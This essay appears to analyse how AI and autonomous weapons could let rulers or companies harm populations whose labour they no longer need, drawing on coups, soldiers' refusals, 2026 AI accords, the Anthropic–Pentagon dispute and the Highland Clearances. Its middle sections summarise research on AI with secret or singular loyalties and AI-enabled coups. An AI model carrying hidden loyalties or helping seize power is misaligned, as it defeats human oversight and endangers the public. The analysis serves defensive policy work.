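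Rivals sometimes help a mistreated population for their own purposes. They can arm it, or embarrass its government in front of countries that both sides want as allies. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to end school segregation, partly because racial discrimination helped Soviet propaganda. That pressure worked on a government that cared what newly independent countries thought of it, and many Americans were already campaigning for the same change. A state that relied on machines might need allies less, though it would probably still want their minerals, ports and markets.

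### Would other countries step in?

Foreign armies have rarely stopped mass killing. The clearest cases since 1945 are India in East Pakistan in 1971, Vietnam in Cambodia and Tanzania in Uganda in 1979, and NATO in Bosnia in 1995 and Kosovo in 1999. Counting smaller or partly successful missions would add a few more, but there have been about 50 episodes of mass killing in that time. These figures leave out any killings that governments decided against because they feared intervention, since nobody can count those.

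The three interventions of the 1970s had other motives too. About 10 million refugees had fled to India, the Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnamese villages, and Uganda had invaded Tanzania. After Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had killed well over a million people, China attacked Vietnam, and the United States supported letting the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat at the United Nations. Two weeks into the Rwandan genocide in 1994, the Security Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 soldiers to 270. A Rwandan rebel army ended the killing three months later.

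Intervention by other governments can work. The political scientist Matthew Krain studied genocides and similar political killings between 1955 and 1997 and found that foreign forces reduced the killing when they opposed the killers or helped the victims. Neutral forces made no clear difference.

However, no foreign army has ever invaded a nuclear-armed state to protect its inhabitants, and the countries with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Their leaders also seem reluctant to be judged by outsiders. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the presidents of the United States, China and Russia jointly declared that the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and crimes against humanity, must respect the limits of its authority. None of the three countries is a member of the court.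 Displaced people in a small country without nuclear weapons would have a better chance of rescue if a stronger neighbour had its own reasons to act.

### What companies and governments can do to each other

A government can cancel an AI company's contracts, regulate it, block its exports or take it over. A company can refuse to supply its models or restrict what they will do. Anthropic has already clashed with the US government over military use of its models. A company can also threaten to move its data centres abroad, although Donald Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build them there, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

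A government needs only one willing supplier, so a company's refusal may not stop it. If five companies refuse to help track displaced people and a sixth agrees, the government gets its tracking system and the sixth company gets the contract. To prevent this, all six would have to agree to refuse. Employers have struggled to keep similar agreements even with the state's help, and these companies would have to keep theirs while the state opposed it.

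Two parties who can each block the other may still prefer a bargain. Suppose a government and a company each have a payoff of 10 now and would each get 5 if they fought. If the company gives the government a surveillance system in return for a tax exemption, each gets 14 and the public loses 20. Either could veto this deal, but they don't want to because both gain from it. They might argue over who gets 13 and who gets 15, and an outsider could easily mistake that dispute for a check on their power.

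Britain had an arrangement like this with the East India Company, which had conquered Bengal with its own army. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, effectively a share of its new Indian revenues. When famine killed millions of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, the company kept collecting the land tax, and in 1771 it collected more than it had before the famine. Some members of Parliament were horrified, but Parliament passed its first serious law to control the company only in 1773, after the company had run short of money, stopped its payments and asked for a loan.

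The public is safer when the government or the AI company depends on it. An elected government that makes a deal with an AI company to harm displaced people can lose office, and the company can lose engineers. OpenAI's president faced that risk when his employees objected to his political donations. Mass displacement could weaken both kinds of dependence. For example, a company whose AI systems did its research would need few engineers.

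### What they managed to agree on in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies and both leading AI powers said they wanted some restraint, which gave them a chance to show how well they could coordinate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Accepting evaluators was the only part of the plan a company could carry out alone. Coordinating the pace required rivals to agree, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

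Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that voluntary pauses by the industry couldn't end the race between governments.

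At the end of September, the White House and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

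The signatories met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

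Anyone can check in January whether the auditors exist, so the accord is more than a statement of good intentions. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and because the accord is voluntary, there is no fine for missing a date. The milestones also mainly concern models that misbehave, for example by getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a model that followed its owner's instructions to harm people could pass every test of that kind.

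The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

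Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details, KJZZ reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. In China's account of the meeting, reported by the state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. Both this principle and the agreement Bessent described would allow a single person to order a major military operation.

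| Step in 2026 | Legal force | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with six companies | None: voluntary | Dates set for auditors, standards and board reviews |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None: a joint announcement | Leaders met in November; no report that the channel was working |
| Human involvement in major military operations | None: a spoken understanding | No published text |
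| US limits on remote access to advanced chips | Binding rules from the Commerce Department | Issued on 16 November; China objected |

Only one step in the table is binding, and a government took it against its rival three days before the summit. In the same week, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA. The declaration is also only a statement of intent, but it suggests that governments find it easier to agree to keep AI from others than to limit their own.

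Some of this may be a matter of time. The first meeting of the US–China dialogue was due within two months of its creation, and arms-control treaties have taken years to negotiate. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent warned before the summit that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", but he still expected them to share methods of testing advanced models.

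### If they can't agree on restraint, could they agree on harm?

People who can't agree to slow AI development might still attack everyone else, because an attack may need only a few participants, or one. Slowing down usually requires everyone to take part, since one company that races ahead can make the others feel foolish for waiting.

Suppose there are six AI companies, each with a 90% chance of keeping a promise of restraint and a 10% chance of being willing to help a government harm displaced people. If their choices are independent, the chances are:

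| What has to happen | Chance |
|---|---|
| All six keep the promise | 53% |
| All six are willing to help do harm | 1 in a million |
| At least three are willing | 1.6% |
| At least one is willing | 47% |

So the same six companies could fail at restraint about half the time and include a willing helper about half the time, yet almost never manage a conspiracy that needed all of them. But their choices wouldn't be independent. A government could pressure all six at once, and a company might agree to help because it thought a competitor would do it anyway. Both would make joint harm more likely than in the table.

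If AI companies can't slow down because each fears losing ground to the others, that fear would make it harder for them to organise a joint attack on displaced people. But it would also make neglect of those people more likely, as it does among owners who have to keep reinvesting.

Success could also have mixed effects. Auditors and incident channels would make it easier to notice a company or government preparing to use AI against the public. But regular meetings between six companies and the White House would also give them a place to make other bargains, as the Chamber of Mines did for South Africa's mine owners. An agreement that limited who could build advanced AI might reduce accidents, but it might also reduce the number of people who had to agree before the technology could be used against everyone else.

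*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. With 20 companies instead of six, a harm that needed half of them to take part would be very unlikely, but the chance that at least one was willing to help would rise from 47% to 88%. Spreading the technology is therefore a good defence only if no single holder could do much damage while the rest opposed it.

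## What changes when soldiers can be replaced by autonomous weapons?

Today, a ruler who wanted to attack displaced people would need many soldiers and police to empty the houses, guard the camps and shoot anyone who resisted. Those soldiers and police could refuse, join the victims, or seize power themselves. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, could remove the need for their cooperation.

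### Why rulers fear their own armies

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Between 1950 and 2010, soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Many rulers have weakened their armies to prevent coups. Saddam Hussein kept Iraq's regular army out of Baghdad and relied on a separate guard for his protection. This made a coup harder, but it also made it harder for Iraq's forces to fight together.

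In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that the usual account leaves out the enemy. Officers who overthrow a ruler still have to face whatever threatened him, and the coup may have weakened their forces. Suppose an army has a strength of 10, and its chance of beating an enemy is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Loyal officers get 60 if they beat the enemy. A coup succeeds 80% of the time and uses up half of the army's strength, but the officers get 100 if they then beat the enemy as well. With these invented numbers, their expected payoffs are:

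| Enemy's strength | Officers stay loyal | Officers attempt a coup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 57 |
| 20 | 20 | 16 |

McMahon and Slantchev conclude that serious threats make armies more loyal, the reverse of the traditional view, because officers gain from a coup when the enemy is weak but lose from one when it is strong. In their account, the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about the threat, since a ruler who overestimates how worried his officers are about the enemy may do too little to keep them loyal.

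For many autocrats, the most serious enemy is their own population. If displaced people could no longer revolt, officers who staged a coup would face less resistance afterward, so the ruler would have more reason to fear one. He would then want to replace his officers with machines, even if he had no plans to harm anybody else.

### When soldiers have refused

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig to demand reforms. The East German government had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. But some militiamen had refused to take part, and local party officials pulled the forces back after failing to get a clear instruction from Berlin. An even larger crowd marched the following week, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

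In Tunisia, police killed many protesters in the weeks before President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled in January 2011, but the army didn't help them crush the protests. According to a popular story, General Rachid Ammar refused an order to fire on the crowds, though later accounts cast doubt on whether Ben Ali ever gave the army such an order. There is better evidence that on the day Ben Ali fled, the head of a police anti-terrorism unit detained some of the president's in-laws at Tunis airport on his own initiative. Ben Ali's security forces were no longer acting together, and he had no other force to send.

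In May 1989 China's leaders ordered General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, to lead his troops into Beijing against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. He refused, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army went in under other officers, and the leaders also brought units from several other parts of the country. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way into the city. Estimates of how many people they killed range from several hundred to a few thousand.

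Xu's refusal was probably clearer and braver than anything the officials in Leipzig did, but it saved few people, if any. Refusal protects people when it spreads or when the person who refuses is hard to replace, and a government with a large army can usually find another general.

Statistics suggest that soldiers' loyalty strongly affects whether resistance campaigns succeed. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In a 2008 article from the same project, they reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This must be a ratio of odds, since a 10% chance of success can't become 46 times larger. Multiplying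 the odds by 46 would raise a 10% chance to about 84%. The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of defections, since soldiers are more willing to change sides when a government already looks likely to fall.

Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful since then. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of those since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent campaigns. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the nonviolent campaigns, which had become smaller and relied more on street protests than on strikes. But governments had also learned from earlier revolutions, and those lessons can include how to keep their forces loyal.

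So human soldiers are an unreliable protection, since the organizers of past mass killings found enough people to carry them out. Still, a ruler can't know how many soldiers will refuse, and he may lose power if half the army disobeys an order. This uncertainty restrains rulers even when no soldier would have refused.

### How AI could make consent unnecessary

Forethought's report argues that AI could remove this uncertainty for a ruler or would-be ruler. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Nobody has such robots yet.

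The most straightforward danger is singular loyalty, where the machines are loyal to one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect armies to buy machines that openly put one person above the law, because officials would object. They describe a less dramatic route, in which a military hurries to buy robots during a crisis with a foreign rival, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if they conflict. He may not be planning a coup when he asks for this, but he or a successor could discover years later that the robots would carry one out.

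A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. An AI system could appear to serve an army while really serving someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive of the company that built it. Once AI systems do most of the design work on their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any engineer knowing. Forethought's report says this was not possible in early 2025. Researchers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was crude, and inserting it into a prominent system unnoticed would have been very difficult. The report says detection methods will probably improve too, so it is unclear whether hiding loyalties or detecting them will become easier. It warns that the company with the best AI might be the only one able to check it.

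Exclusive access to advanced AI is a danger even if no army buys autonomous weapons. A few executives or officials with much better AI than everyone else could have better political strategy, better propaganda and an advantage in cyber conflict. They might use these to win control of existing institutions step by step. They would still need many people's cooperation, but they would be much better at getting it.

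With singular or secret loyalty, the controller's coordination problem largely disappears. In the coup game, each of the two security chiefs had to be about 79% sure of the other before joining. If one person controlled both forces through obedient machines, he would get his payoff of 4 without having to guess what anyone else would do. The same is true in the coalition model, where a coalition of one is always stable. A general with 10 units of power can take them to another coalition, but a machine with singular loyalty can't, so its power always counts as its controller's. The controller could later get rid of his allies, since he would no longer need them.

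A coup leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, provided that the other forces stayed out. Human units might be especially willing to stay out if the alternative was to fight machines that don't get tired or frightened.

People would still have to design, buy and deploy these weapons, and many of them could object at that stage. But an engineer who makes a drone more reliable, or a legislator who funds it, isn't agreeing to a coup or a massacre and may find both unthinkable. By the time someone gives an order they would have refused, he may not need them. Generals and the moderately rich therefore have more power to prevent singular loyalty, in which the weapons obey only one person, before deployment than after it. However, the danger is also easier to dismiss before deployment.

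### What weapons can do now, and the rules on using them

Some weapons have picked their own targets for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one if it finds any. In Ukraine, some drones can fly the last stretch to a target by themselves after an operator chooses it, which helps when the enemy jams the radio link.

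All of these machines do narrow jobs, and people still transport, launch and repair them. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. A machine that can hit a tank can't search a block of flats, guard prisoners or run a checkpoint for a year. Any attack on a large population would need that kind of work, which is still far beyond the weapons armies use.

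Armies use advanced AI models mostly for tasks outside autonomous weapons. Anthropic says the US Defense Department has used its models for work such as analysing intelligence and planning operations. The department is not publicly known to use Anthropic's model Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). This could change quickly. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

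American policy allows autonomous weapons. The main document is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which the department last updated in January 2023. It separates weapons by what the operator does:

| Kind of weapon | The operator's part |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous ("in the loop") | Chooses the individual targets or specific groups of targets |
| Human-supervised ("on the loop") | Watches, and can stop an attack |
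| Fully autonomous ("out of the loop") | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets |

The directive requires all of them to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a person can meet this requirement by assessing the situation, deciding that using the weapon would be lawful and careful, and sending it out. The requirement doesn't mean that anyone has to approve each target or control the weapon by hand.

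The rule could prevent many accidents, but it doesn't specify how many people must agree. A single commander could exercise the required judgement and send out a thousand machines. The reported understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement has the same gap. For people who fear a massacre by machines, the number of humans who can stop an order matters more than whether a human gave it.

The directive is also only the department's own policy, which the defense secretary can change. Congress requires the secretary to report any change within 30 days, and to report each year until 2029 on the approval and use of lethal autonomous weapons, but these duties wouldn't stop the secretary from making a change. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on how the department may use AI models or how reliable they have to be. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't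 Need an Overhaul*, argues that nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that the existing definitions need an update.

No treaty bans autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them since 2014 under a UN convention on inhumane weapons, and have asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. No single country can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks on autonomous weapons in December 2024, but its resolutions aren't binding.

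Even a good treaty might not protect displaced people, because the UN convention is part of the law of war and covers only armed conflicts, including civil wars. A government that sent machines to clear people from their homes could call this policing and argue that the treaty didn't apply.

### Who could still say no?

A ruler with an army of machines would still depend on some people. Today they include the companies that supply the software, the crews who maintain the weapons and the officers who command them. Each group offers some protection, but how much depends on who is trying to misuse the machines.

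Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent companies. This is a good defence against a company that has secretly made its products loyal to itself, since its machines would then face others that it didn't control. But it does little to protect against a head of state, who would have as much control with five suppliers as with one if they all trained their machines to obey him.

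Maintenance crews could refuse to work, as soldiers can, but their strike would take effect slowly because drones that are ready to fly can still kill people before they need repairs. The crews are also far from the victims and may not know what the drones are being used for. If automation had displaced workers on a large scale, machines would probably do the repairs too.

Officers are a stronger check if several of them must approve an order before the machines carry it out. Forethought suggests that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that some orders should require several senior officials, perhaps with a veto for judges. This would deliberately restore the coordination problem, because a ruler who needed the consent of five independent officials would have to find five people willing to take part in a massacre. But the rule would only delay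 him if he could dismiss all five and appoint his friends.

Police forces, regional militias and foreign armies could fight back if they had autonomous weapons of their own. That might deter an attack, or it might start a civil war in which displaced people were the first to die. It would also mean letting many different authorities hold dangerous weapons, which governments understandably dislike.

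| Safeguard | Against a ruler whom the machines openly obey | Against a company with hidden control |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Weak: all of their machines take his orders | Strong, if the other machines would intervene |
| Several officials must approve orders | Strong, unless he can replace them all | Weak: hidden commands would bypass them |
| Machines trained to refuse unlawful orders | Strong, unless he can have them retrained | Weak: the hidden loyalty would take priority |
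| Independent inspection of the software | Useful: it would reveal whom the machines obey | Strong, if the inspectors can find what is hidden |

No safeguard in the table is strong in both columns without a condition, so an army that adopted only one would still be vulnerable. Several also depend on a legislature or court that can make the army keep them.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

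If soldiers' refusals have protected people, engineers could try to build refusal into the machines. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They warn of "AI henchmen", AI agents that would break the law out of loyalty to the person they work for. Designers need to train AI agents to obey the law because the agents lack a human henchman's selfish reason to refuse, the risk of prison.

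O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on people, without necessarily giving them rights. They also suggest that governments should use agents in the most sensitive posts only if those agents are law-following. American service members already have similar duties. They must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out an obviously illegal one.

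An army built this way would stop a ruler who ordered murder, as long as murder was still a crime. It could be more dependable than a human army, because machines wouldn't obey out of fear or peer pressure. General Xu's superiors could replace him with another officer, but every machine with the same training would refuse the same order.

Retraining autonomous weapons that are built to reject certain orders would be like replacing a general who refuses to carry them out. If a ruler can have the weapons retrained, one order to a technician might remove the safeguards from the whole army at once. The protection therefore depends on who is allowed to change the software and how many people have to agree.

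Law-following machines would also carry out cruel laws. They would have arrested miners under South Africa's pass laws. They might have entered Beijing in 1989, since the premier had formally declared martial law there, although a machine that also applied the rest of Chinese law might not have fired. Human soldiers have sometimes refused orders because the orders were wrong, even though they were probably legal.

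Sometimes the law is unclear. The US Insurrection Act lets a president use troops against a rebellion at home and gives him wide discretion to decide whether one exists. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal. Human officers have no good answer either, but they would probably disagree with one another, so no faction could count on the whole army. Machines with identical training would all make the same choice.

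Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its model to behave, tries to cover some of these gaps. It says that people who seized power illegitimately have needed "many hands", such as soldiers and officials, and that replacing those people with AI could remove a check. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these hands and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether someone is gaining power legitimately, Claude is meant to consider the law and also whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether courts or elections can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

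This is closer to conscience than to law, and might stop some harms that a purely law-following machine would allow. But the constitution describes what Anthropic intends, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will behave that way. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution, which covers its general-access models. The company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### Does the builder then hold the veto?

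A company that decides which orders an army's machines will refuse has some power over the army. If it can train them to refuse to carry out a massacre, it could also train them to refuse to fight a war that its chief executive opposes. Voters can't remove the chief executive, so it is reasonable to ask why his judgement should override an elected government's.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this objection for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he worries about the uncertainty for commanders if a supplier they rely on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

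The objection is strongest if refusals are broad, secret or easy for the company to change, and weaker if they cover a short, public list of acts that are already crimes. Vetoing a massacre is also a different kind of power from commanding an army, because a machine that only refuses can't attack anyone. A mistaken refusal could still get soldiers killed, so an army needs to know beforehand what its machines won't do.

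The best answer is probably to take the decision away from the company. A legislature could write the list, and inspectors could test whether every supplier's machines follow it. Neither the company nor the president could then change the list alone. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disputed a similar question, with no such law to settle it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

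American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers, which allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the defence department used the model.

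In the autumn of 2025, the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company believed that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. If that is right, a government could learn an enormous amount about its citizens without breaking any law, so a limit to "lawful" uses protects them less than it seems to.

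The department held that a supplier shouldn't decide such things. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides disagreed more about who could stop the military from changing its policy than about what the policy should be.

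Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The district court later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

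Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said defence contractors could no longer do business with it. In early March the department formally declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged both decisions in court.

On 27 August the California court ruled that the first designation was illegal and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority could reach a different result without rejecting the California ruling. The majority also concluded that the designation was a response to the contract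 dispute and not to Anthropic's public views.

The appeals court's reasoning matters more for displaced people than the fate of one contract. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority held that the way Anthropic trained the model could still constrain military operations. The department feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission, and the majority found this fear reasonable even though Anthropic had no hostile intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers at one government agency. According to the California court, they were Centers for Disease Control and Prevention staff using an ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic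 had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. But her colleague Gregory Katsas raised a problem that applies to any promise about AI. He said that AI would be totally different in three months, so a government that is satisfied with one model can't be sure about the next. The public has the same problem, because people learn little about whether a new model would help with a massacre from the fact that the previous one reliably refused.

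Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

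Anthropic's refusal resembles General Xu's in that the government could turn to someone else. Unlike Xu, Anthropic could refuse publicly, sue and win part of its case. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government may find it harder to replace the people who work for rival suppliers than to switch suppliers, at least while AI companies still need engineers.

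The ruling also affects companies' incentives. If a model's tendency to refuse can get its maker excluded from military contracts, a company that wants those contracts will try to sell a model that refuses as little as possible. A model that refuses only illegal orders is compatible in principle with the department's demands, since the department asked only for lawful use, and the appeals court didn't consider such a model. But a commander under fire may see any machine that stops to judge his orders as defective. Without a law requiring every supplier to build in the same refusals, companies that left them out would have the advantage.

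## What does history show about populations that elites did not need?

No ruler has yet had an army of machines, but elites have often had people on their land whose work they didn't want. Five cases, all from before 1933, show how such elites behaved and how two of them treated people they did need. Four questions apply to each case: whether the powerful needed the group's labour, who had to cooperate to harm it, what held those people together, and what stopped or limited the harm. The Scottish Highlands are the most useful case, because within about 50 years landowners there went from trying to keep people to paying them to leave.

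### The Highlands while landowners needed people

In the late eighteenth century, Highland landowners found that they could earn much more from large sheep farms than from small tenants. Rents on the Glengarry estate rose from £732 in 1768 to £4,184 in 1802, and by 1796 more than 60,000 sheep grazed in the area (Cameron 2015, *The Highland Clearances*). Sheep farmers planned on one shepherd for every 600 sheep (Devine 1987), so about 100 people could have tended all these sheep.

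The landowners evicted tenants to make room for sheep, but at first they didn't want the tenants to go far. They moved many to the coast and gave them crofts, smallholdings too small to feed a family, so that they had to earn money for the rent. In the west and the islands, the crofters earned much of it by making kelp, which meant gathering and burning seaweed to produce alkali for soap and glass. By 1815 kelp employed 25,000 to 30,000 people, and most of the profit went to the landowners. The army also recruited nearly 75,000 Highlanders between 1756 and 1815. Despite the evictions, the population of the four main Highland counties rose from about 193,000 in 1755 to 310,000 in 1831.

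Many tenants preferred to emigrate to North America, and a landowner who lost them lost his kelp workers. In 1803 Parliament passed the Passenger Vessels Act, which made the crossing more expensive by requiring ships to carry fewer emigrants and more food. The Highland Society, a landowners' association, claimed credit for the Act and said it wanted to protect passengers. Cameron thinks this humanitarian argument hid the landowners' real motives.

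The Earl of Selkirk ridiculed the Society in the book reproduced in Electric Scotland's *On Emigration and the State of the Highlands*, though he promoted emigration and so had his own interest in the matter. The Society had said that every passenger, even a baby, absolutely needed seven pounds of meat a week, but a survey had found Highland farming families who ate less than five pounds a year. Its alarming reports about emigration seemed to come from Benbecula, one of the main kelp islands.

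Landowners could hardly curb emigration individually, because none of them could raise the price of a ticket. The Act raised it for all of them at once, much as the laws against enticing workers helped employers whose cartels were failing. Few landowners had to do anything to get the Act passed. Selkirk, a member of the Society, wrote that a very small proportion of the members ran it and that perhaps nine-tenths scarcely heard what it was doing in their name.

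It is less clear how many people the Act kept at home. Cameron says it reduced emigration. Selkirk expected it to stop few people, because tenants could usually pay the fare by selling their livestock, though they would arrive in America poorer. Britain had also gone back to war with France a month before the Act passed, and war discouraged emigration anyway.

### The Highlands after kelp

The price of kelp fell from about £10 a ton in 1810 to £3 13s in 1828. Peace had let in foreign competitors, and chemists had found cheaper ways to make alkali. The army was sending its Highlanders home at the same time. Landowners who had wanted to keep their tenants now called them "redundant" and pressed the government to help them leave, and in 1827 it lifted the emigration restrictions that dated from 1803, according to Auer, in *Scotland and the Scots, 1707-2007*.

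The dates of the Highland evictions don't quite fit the explanation that landowners kept people while kelp was profitable and evicted them when it wasn't. The most notorious evictions, on the Sutherland estate, removed between 8,000 and 10,000 people from about 1807 to the early 1820s, when landowners still wanted workers on the coast. The main wave of expulsions overseas came in the 1840s and 1850s, some 20 years after the kelp price collapsed. In the meantime, crofters lived on potatoes and seasonal work in the Lowlands.

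Keeping them alive became more expensive in the 1840s. Parliament reformed the Scottish poor law in 1845, and blight destroyed the potato crop in 1846. Landowners, who largely paid for poor relief, feared they would have to support able-bodied people too. As in the model in *Strategic Mass Killings*, a group whose work was worth little was in most danger when the powerful also owed it something.

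Landowners offered many tenants free passage to Canada or Australia, but would evict them whether or not they accepted. People at the time called this "compulsory emigration". Devine estimates that landowners and charities paid for about 16,000 people to leave between 1846 and 1856. From 1851 the state lent landowners money for the fares at low interest, and from 1852 an emigration society helped landowners who paid a third of the cost themselves. One landowner, quoted by Auer, thought it would be insane to miss this chance of "getting rid of our surplus population".

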